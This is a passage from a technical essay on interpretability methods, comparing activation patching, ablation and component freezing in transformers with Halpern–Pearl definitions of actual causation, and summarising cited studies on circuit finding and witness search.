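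Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "sufficient". In the usual reading, a component is sufficient if restoring it brings the answer back. Joshi and colleagues instead call an intervention sufficient if it changes the output. If noising the MLP removes "Rome", the noising was sufficient in their sense and the MLP's clean value was necessary to maintain "Rome", so the two descriptions are compatible.

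Joshi and colleagues' point about specific inputs is a strong objection to averaged scores, but it doesn't apply to a single run whose result the researcher has kept. To answer a counterfactual question, we normally have to infer the circumstances of the case, change one thing, and work out what follows. In a network, the prompt and weights give us the circumstances exactly, and the patched forward pass makes the change and computes the result. If the researcher also reports which components were frozen and at what values, we can use the run to answer the question Joshi and colleagues say necessity requires.

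They are also right that necessity in one run doesn't make a component the only mechanism. Noising either input of an AND circuit could remove the answer, so neither input is the whole mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite findings that many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency even when researchers test each circuit as a whole.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. As a practical step towards closing this gap, they endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test both directions, which is close to the usual practice.

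### Patching compared with deletion

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that sufficiency under patching and necessity under ablation depend on different quantities. The proof assumes that:

- each component adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the input;
- changing one component leaves all the others as they were;
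- the model's decision depends only on whether a linear score of the residual stream is positive or negative.

Let αᵢ(*x*) be component *i*'s number on input *x*, and βᵢ the amount that one unit of the component adds to the score. The donor input *A* has a positive score and the receiver *B* a negative one. Khemais's Theorem 2 then gives two results for the receiver:

- Copying the component's value from *A* into *B* changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(*A*) − αᵢ(*B*)).
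- Deleting the component from *B* changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(*B*).

The effect of patching a component depends on how much the component differs between the inputs, while the effect of deleting it depends on its level on one input. Neither quantity limits the other. Khemais constructs cases where patching any one component flips the decision but deleting any one component does not.

Both of this theorem's interventions are on the receiver, so it doesn't compare denoising with noising. To compare them, we can take *A* as the clean input and *B* as the corrupted one, and patch in both directions. The table does this for Khemais's two-component construction, with β = 1 and each component's number equal to 1 on *A* and −0.5 on *B*.

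| Change to one component | Score before | Score after | Decision flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise it on *B* | −1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Delete it on *B* | −1 | −0.5 | No |
| Noise it on *A* | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Delete it on *A* | 2 | 1 | No |

Noising and denoising both change the score by 1.5. The two changes are equal for any component in Khemais's model, because its effects add up with no interaction. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine the usual pairing of noising with denoising. They give different verdicts here only because *A* starts further from zero than *B*.

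The theorem does matter when researchers use ablation to test necessity and patching to test sufficiency. For example, patching between the landmark prompts won't detect a component that responds only to the sentence being English, but deleting that component could destroy the answer. The component is then necessary for answering at all, but not for answering "Rome" instead of "Paris". *reward-lens* avoids this confusion by listing zero ablation separately from noising, as a test of what removing a component does.

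Mean ablation matches noising only if the component's corrupted value equals its average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that an average activation may not occur on any input, so mean ablation defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction.

Khemais studies ablations that edit a network's weights, and proves that, for a single component, editing the weights gives the same result as overwriting the output during the run. Deletion therefore differs from noising in the replacement value. The Halpern–Pearl definitions allow any alternative value in the component's range, so zero can be a legitimate choice of *x′*, but setting the component to zero tests a different counterfactual from setting it to its corrupted value.

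The assumption that other components stay as they were often fails in real networks. For example, deleting a head changes the input to the MLP in its own layer. In 39 ablation experiments on small transformers, Khemais's model predicted the edited network less accurately when this response was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

### Whether a result carries over to another background

A component that is necessary or sufficient in one run may not be so after another component changes. In a hypothetical example from Kadu and colleagues, patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5. They show that patching one component at a time is generally not enough to determine whether the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head had changed.

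Suppose the earlier head's output is *a*, with a clean value of *a*₀, and the later head normally computes *b* = *ma* + *c*. If we patch the earlier head and let the later one respond, *b* − *ma* − *c* is zero. If we patch only the later head, *a* − *a*₀ is zero. An interaction proportional to (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*) is therefore zero in both cases, however large it is when we change both heads independently.

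Kadu and colleagues measure the interaction by changing the earlier head and then comparing two further runs, one with the later head at its clean output and one with a replacement output. They tried this in GPT-2 small with a name mover and an earlier head that steers it away from the repeated name. Changing the earlier head shifted the name mover's effect by just 2.62% of its usual size in the median run. They repeated the test on 24 new prompts, and all eight sentence templates met the criteria they had set in advance, but they still describe the result as exploratory.

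Changing the earlier head can change the verdict even if the name mover's effect stays the same, because it can also change the starting lead. If noising the name mover always lowers the lead by 2 and the threshold is 0, the name mover's clean value is necessary when the lead starts at 1 but not when it starts at 3.

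## How should the frozen components and their values be chosen?

Under the modified definition, we only have to choose which components to freeze, because their values must be the clean ones. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, we also have to choose the values. A corrupted prompt supplies one value for each component, but these values can mislead us even though they come from a real run.

### An antidote without a poison

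Halpern discusses an example from Hitchcock. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote, which would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote didn't cause the survival, because there was no poison to neutralise.

To compare this with patching, let the clean run have the antidote and no poison, and the corrupted run have the poison and no antidote.

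| Run | Antidote | Poison | Victim survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrupted | No | Yes | No |
| Noise the antidote | No | No | Yes |
| Denoise the antidote | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Denoising the antidote saves the victim from a poison that is present only in the corrupted run. If we used this result to explain the clean run, we would wrongly conclude that the antidote saved the victim there too, even though there was no poison.

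The same thing could happen in a network. Suppose a misleading phrase in the corrupted prompt activates a head that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Another component can block that head, and it is active on the clean prompt but inactive on the corrupted one. Denoising this component restores the clean answer, although it had nothing to block on the clean prompt, which lacks the misleading phrase.

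Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the antidote is a cause of the survival. If we freeze the poison at its corrupted value (poison present), the victim dies without the antidote and survives with it. The 2005 definition also requires the victim to survive with the antidote when the poison returns to its clean value, and the victim does. The modified definition doesn't let us freeze the poison at its corrupted value, so the antidote isn't a cause by itself. It is still part of a cause, because removing the antidote and adding the poison would together have killed the victim, while neither change alone would have. Halpern finds this verdict fairly reasonable but accepts that intuitions may differ.

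The 2005 update rejected the false cause in the gun example, but it doesn't help with the antidote. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. Many people would call the lightning a cause but not the antidote, yet the two cases have the same equations. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) concludes from such pairs that a definition of actual cause needs more information than the equations contain.

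### Normality and responsibility

Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A witness counts only if its situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. In their example, someone usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but one day bad traffic delays them until 6:10. We blame the traffic, not their leaving at 5:30 instead of 5:20, because lighter traffic would have been more normal and leaving at 5:20 would not.

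For the antidote, the witness is the situation with poison and no antidote. Halpern argues that this situation is not at least as normal as the actual one, so the witness doesn't count. The antidote is then not part of a cause under any of the three definitions.

Halpern and Hitchcock note that "normal" can refer to statistics, moral obligations, social conventions or what is typical of a kind of thing, and that we have to justify our choice. The obvious choice for a network, how often a state occurs on ordinary text, gives little protection against a misleading denoising result. The situation where the effect is absent has to be normal, and in denoising that situation is the corrupted run. This run is a complete forward pass on an ordinary prompt such as "The Louvre is in", which is about as normal as "The Colosseum is in".

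With noising, the effect is absent in the patched run, which mixes values from two prompts and may never occur without patching. A rule based on frequency could therefore accept a witness with corrupted values and reject one with clean values, whereas the modified definition does the opposite.

Normality can fail to exclude unwanted witnesses in everyday cases too. In a version of the train example, both tracks are blocked, an engineer switches the train from the left track to the right, and the train doesn't arrive. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the switch is a cause of the train not arriving, because the train would have arrived without the switch if the left track had been clear. Halpern reports Schumacher's point that normality can't exclude this witness, since a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified definition excludes it because the left track was actually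 blocked.

We can grade doubtful causes instead of excluding them. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of other changes we must make before the effect depends on the cause. The antidote has a responsibility of 1/2 because we first have to add the poison. In the election that a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, seven supporters have to switch before one more vote decides the result, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/8. Freezing a variable at its actual value doesn't add to *N*, so we can hold Billy's rock to its actual miss and Suzy's throw still has a responsibility of 1.

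This measure doesn't separate the antidote from the lightning, which also scores 1/2, but it does show how little some denoising results establish. Suppose a component restores the answer, and the corrupted background passes the tests of the 2005 definition. If 99 of the frozen variables differ between the two prompts, the result shows only that the component's responsibility is at least 1/100. It could be higher, because changing fewer variables may reveal the same dependence. When any two of three components are enough for the answer, corrupting one makes the answer depend on both of the others, so each component's responsibility is 1/2.

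### States the network never reaches by itself

Freezing components at their clean values keeps out threats from the corrupted prompt, but it can create a state that the network would never produce. In Halpern's second version of the coffee story, the assassin adds poison only if the bodyguard adds the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Both go into the coffee, and the victim survives. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, so the victim would have survived anyway. But if we freeze the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, the victim dies. The antidote is therefore a cause under all three definitions, although the witness has poison without antidote, which the story rules out. Halpern again uses normality to exclude this witness.

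Our numerical example has this structure, where *a* corresponds to the antidote and *b* to the poison. The lead of "Rome" on the clean prompt was 3*a* + 2(1 − *b*), which exceeds the threshold of 1 if *a* is on or *b* is off. To show that *a* was a cause, we switched it off and kept *b* on, although *b* always copies *a* unless we intervene.

Rejecting every witness that breaks an equation in this way would also reject Suzy's throw as a cause under the modified definition. Its witness is a situation where Billy throws accurately, Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock still misses. Suzy's story and the coffee story have the same equations. Once Billy has thrown, his rock hits exactly when Suzy doesn't throw, and the bottle breaks if either rock hits. In the coffee story, the coffee is free of poison exactly when the bodyguard adds no antidote, and the victim survives if the coffee contains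 the antidote or is free of poison. Suzy's throw corresponds to the antidote, and a hit by Billy's rock corresponds to poison-free coffee, so no rule based on the equations alone can accept the throw as a cause and reject the antidote.

When we noise an earlier component of a network, a later head may start supporting the right answer, like Billy's rock, or stop opposing it, like the poison. Both responses can raise the right answer's lead by the same amount, and freezing the later head prevents either one. The frozen run shows whether the answer depends on the earlier component when the later head's contribution is held at its value on the clean prompt. To find out what the network would do without the earlier component, we should freeze nothing.

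Patching creates a mismatch between a component's value and its inputs, even when nothing is frozen. Noising gives the component a value that its clean inputs would not produce, and denoising gives it one that its corrupted inputs would not produce. Each frozen component that would otherwise have changed adds another mismatch, and only the unpatched clean and corrupted runs have none.

Urbaniak and colleagues show that impossible combinations of feature values can make the scores undefined in SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among input features. In their bank example, an applicant with good credit can't fail a credit check, and the failed check is one of the features. One common form of SHAP treats credit and the failed check as independent, so when it averages over both, it puts about 14% of its weight on good credit with a failed check. The scores are undefined because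 there is no data for this combination. A transformer computes logits for any combination of activations we write into it, so we can't rely on an undefined result to reveal an impossible combination.

### Zeros, averages and the range of possible values

Under the modified definition, we can't freeze components at zeros or averages unless these equal the clean values. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, whether we can do so depends on which values we count as possible for each variable.

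In Halpern's river example, company B counts as a cause under these definitions if company A could have dumped 50 kilograms of pollutant, but not if A could only have dumped 0 or 100. Suppose A dumps 0 half the time and 100 the other half. Freezing A at its average of 50 makes B look like a cause, although A never dumps that amount. An attention head that is either strongly active or almost silent could cause the same problem, because its average output may match neither state.

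Adding a possible value can change what counts as a cause, even if no variable actually takes that value. In one version of Livengood's election, a third candidate receives no votes and the result is 17–2–0. Under the earlier definitions, adding this candidate makes the two votes against the winner causes of the victory. Suppose eight of the winner's supporters switch to the third candidate, making the count 9–2–8. If one of the two opponents also switches to the third candidate, the election is tied at 9–1–9, so the victory depends on that opponent's vote. The modified definition does not count these votes as causes because the winner's supporters did not actually switch.

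Urbaniak and colleagues suggest three criteria for choosing a candidate's alternative values. The values should be plausible under the model, fit the rest of the situation, and not depend on the outcome we are trying to explain. Values from several similar prompts meet these criteria better than zeros do, as long as the researcher doesn't select the prompts by their patching results. The Halpern–Pearl definitions don't impose these criteria.

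### What patching one component at a time leaves open

As we saw, ordinary patching of one component at a time can't detect an interaction proportional to (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*). Here *a* and *b* are the outputs of an earlier and a later component, *a*₀ is the clean value of *a*, and the later component normally computes *b* = *ma* + *c*. Kadu and colleagues show that freezing the later component at its clean value *b*₀ while patching the earlier one can't detect an interaction proportional to (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀).

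Kadu and colleagues suppose that the logit difference is a polynomial in *a* and *b* of degree at most three, which has ten coefficients. Either design determines seven independent combinations of these coefficients and leaves three (30%) undetermined. The undetermined combinations differ between the designs, so running both leaves only one if *m* is not zero. With five components there are 56 coefficients, and ordinary patching of one component at a time leaves 40 combinations (71.4%) undetermined.

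Which interactions ordinary patching can miss also depends on the type of connection. With a normalisation step, it can miss only interactions of the fifth degree or higher. With a softmax, the function that attention heads use to divide their attention, it misses no polynomial interaction. These theorems assume idealised connections and experiments that cover a continuous range of values.

In trained models, single-component patching gave weak evidence about the interactions rather than none. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 experiments on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In every experiment, single-component patching could in principle determine all ten coefficients. But in 171 of them, the interaction (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*) was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when both components were patched than when only one was. The same was true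 of (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀) in 144.

Frozen runs can be hard to predict from ordinary ones. Kadu and colleagues fitted a third-degree polynomial to single-head results from GPT-2's name task, then used it to predict, for pairs of heads, how much the later head's effect would change when the earlier head changed. The median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no change. Running the patch directly avoids this problem, and AC2(aᵐ) requires only the result of that run, not a formula that covers all the others.

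The range of patched values can also distort a comparison between designs. In the single-component experiments, Kadu and colleagues extended the range past each stored value by half the distance between the two. Patching both components seemed worse at detecting some interactions in 105 of the 185 cases when the joint experiments used only values from the second prompt, but in only nine cases when both designs used the same range.

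### How hard is it to find a witness?

If components can be frozen only at their clean values, there are about 134 million possible sets to freeze among the 27 components downstream of a layer 9 head in GPT-2 small. For a layer 0 head, which has 144 downstream components, there are about 2 × 10⁴³.

If we also allow corrupted values, each component can respond freely, be frozen at its clean value or be frozen at its corrupted value, and components that are not downstream matter as well. The 143 other heads alone then have 3¹⁴³ possible settings, or about 2 × 10⁶⁸. The 2001 and 2005 definitions also require sufficiency runs for each setting.

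Halpern compares the definitions by computational complexity, which describes how the difficulty of a problem grows in the worst case:

| Definition | Finding a witness (AC2) | Checking minimality (AC3) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Automatic | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | co-NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

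A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem, and a proposed counterexample to a co-NP problem. Solving a Σ₂ᴾ problem means deciding whether some choice passes every test in a large collection. The earlier definitions have this form because a witness has to work under every combination of resets. Solving a Π₂ᴾ problem means deciding whether every choice passes at least one test. The D classes combine an NP problem with a co-NP problem, or a Σ₂ᴾ problem with a Π₂ᴾ problem.

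Halpern's proof for the modified definition shows why choosing the frozen variables is hard. The proof takes any logical formula about yes-or-no variables *X*₁ to *X*ₙ and makes each of them copy another variable, *X*₀, which is actually 0. The outcome *Y* is 1 if *X*₀ is 1 and the formula is true, and 0 otherwise, so *Y* is actually 0. To test whether *X*₀ caused this, we set *X*₀ to 1 and freeze some of the copies at 0, while the rest become 1. Freezing different copies can produce any pattern of 0s and 1s, so a witness exists exactly when some pattern makes the formula true. A general method for finding witnesses could therefore determine whether any given logical formula can be made true.

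Many networks may be easier than the worst case. In a monotone circuit, for example, ordinary noising already finds every component that has a clean-value witness.

In other circuits, a researcher can start with a small part of the search. For the layer 9 head, this means noising it once with nothing frozen, once with all 27 downstream components frozen, and once with each component frozen alone, for a total of 29 runs. These runs find a witness whenever freezing a single component is enough. Components that contribute more to the right answer in the ordinary noising run than in the clean run are good candidates for freezing together. In our numerical example, *b*'s contribution rises from 0 to 2. Choosing components this way works well when contributions add up, but freezing one component can also change what later ones do.

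### Searching exactly

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) describes a way to find every minimal cause under the modified definition without testing each possibility separately. Each variable can change as part of the candidate cause, stay frozen at its actual value, or respond normally, so 28 variables give 3²⁸ combinations, or about 2.3 × 10¹³.

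Their algorithm takes one candidate cause at a time and leaves the roles of the other variables undecided. It calculates a range that must contain the network's output whichever roles they take. If the prediction stays the same across the whole range, the algorithm discards every combination of those roles. If the prediction changes across the whole range, it has found a witness. Otherwise it decides the role of one more variable and calculates two narrower ranges.

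With a limit of three minutes per case, the method found all minimal causes in models with up to 28 variables and solved about two-thirds of the cases with 30 variables. In 68.7% of the cases there was more than one minimal cause, so a researcher who stops at the first will often miss others.

The method's variables are yes-or-no features of the input, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income or a guarantor. A separate causal model describes how these features affect each other. The network is a single function that turns the features into a score, so the method doesn't cover its internal components. In a case study of the US food assistance programme, Strobel and colleagues found that ignoring the links between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes. Of those causes, 14.9% were spurious according to the causal model.

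We could assign the same three roles to attention heads, with the corrupted-run output as the changed value. But there are about 5 × 10⁶⁸ ways to assign the roles to 144 heads, and we could rule out enough of them only if the calculated ranges stayed narrow through many layers of attention.

### Averaging over witnesses

Urbaniak and colleagues avoid an exhaustive search by changing the question. Instead of asking whether some witness reveals a dependence, their probabilistic causal impact measures how strongly witnesses reveal it on average. To score a variable, the method repeats these steps:

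1. Draw a set of suspects that includes the variable, and a separate set of witnesses.
2. Draw alternative values for the suspects.
3. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values and again with their alternative values, freezing the witnesses at their actual values both times.
4. Score how well the actual values preserve the outcome and how far the alternative values change it.

In a version of the bank example, the bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Without witnesses, her credit scores 0.240 and her gender 0.210. If the method can freeze whether she failed a credit check, her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199, which matches the intuition that her gender mattered more.

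Averaging can also distinguish ordinary causes from flukes. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone starting a fire by dropping a lit match next to a petrol pump. In another story, the person drops the match two hundred feet away, and it lights the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station. In both stories, some witness makes the dropped match a cause. A weighted average can give it a lower score in the second, because that fire depended on an unlikely chain of events.

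Urbaniak and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, a candidate's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause under the modified definition. For an actual cause to receive a positive score, the method must be able to draw every pair of non-overlapping suspect and witness sets, and the alternative values must include ones that could reveal the dependence. The possible witnesses must include the variables we need to freeze. The values of the other suspects must also not determine any suspect's value. This last condition fails if a researcher lists a network's embeddings and all its components as suspects, because the embeddings and earlier components determine the later ones. It holds if the only suspect is one component whose value can vary.

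For a single component, a positive score matches the definition. If a witness exists, the method will sometimes draw it, so the true average is above zero. Conversely, a positive average means that some witness removed the outcome, as AC2(aᵐ) requires. For a group, we still have to check AC3. Urbaniak and colleagues also warn that choosing the highest-scoring set can miss a minimal cause when another cause has fewer members.

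In practice, we can only estimate the average from a limited number of random draws. Suppose just one of the 134 million sets for the layer 9 head is a witness. A thousand draws would have about a 1 in 134,000 chance of finding it. But if freezing one particular component reveals the dependence whatever else we freeze, half of all sets are witnesses, and ten draws would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing them all. An estimated score of zero is therefore weak evidence against a cause unless we know something about how common its witnesses would be.

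### Does freezing components help find circuits?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Their witness-integrated set effect averages the effect of patching over random choices of both the patched set and the frozen set. This average reversed the ranking of GPT-2's name movers and their backups, but it doesn't show whether any single component is a cause. To score a single component, one can compare the average effect of sets that contain it with that of sets of the same size that don't. The sizes have to match because larger sets usually have larger effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that a component with no causal role may still get a nonzero score, so a positive score doesn't establish that a component is an actual cause.

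Sampling enough sets for every component takes too long in large models. The search algorithm JuntaLearner instead learns to draw attention heads from high-scoring sets more often as it shrinks the sets. The default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2, and fall from 142 to 7 for Llama-3.1-8B. At each step, the algorithm can freeze none, half or all of the heads downstream of the set.

The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of heads in the model. On Llama's slowest task, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while noising each of the model's 1,024 heads separately took 97 minutes. On the smaller models, training took two to eight times as long as noising each head separately.

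Vaidyanathan and colleagues then estimated how freezing all the downstream heads during training, rather than none, changed the quality of the resulting circuits. Task specificity is the damage that removing a circuit does to its own task, minus the average damage to other tasks. The table gives each estimated change divided by its standard deviation.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
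|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing the circuit | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Faithfulness | −0.6 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Task specificity | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.5 |

Freezing lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, but by less than one standard deviation, so the evidence of harm is weak. On Qwen3 it improved task specificity and lowered the other two scores, with the clearest change in faithfulness. For each of Qwen3's five tasks, the configuration with the best task specificity froze heads during training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they didn't test this. The default configurations for all three models freeze nothing.

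The scores may be lower because freezing every downstream head blocks a head's influence through later heads outside the set, so training can undervalue heads that act mainly through others. Drawing large sets also reduces the need for freezing, because if the algorithm noises a primary head together with its backup, the backup can't take over.

The evaluation also favours training without freezing, because all the unpatched heads can respond while removal damage and faithfulness are measured, so backup heads can still mask the effect of a primary head. To judge a candidate head on a particular prompt, a researcher could use the learned ranking to choose which heads to freeze first, then noise the candidate while holding those heads at their clean values.
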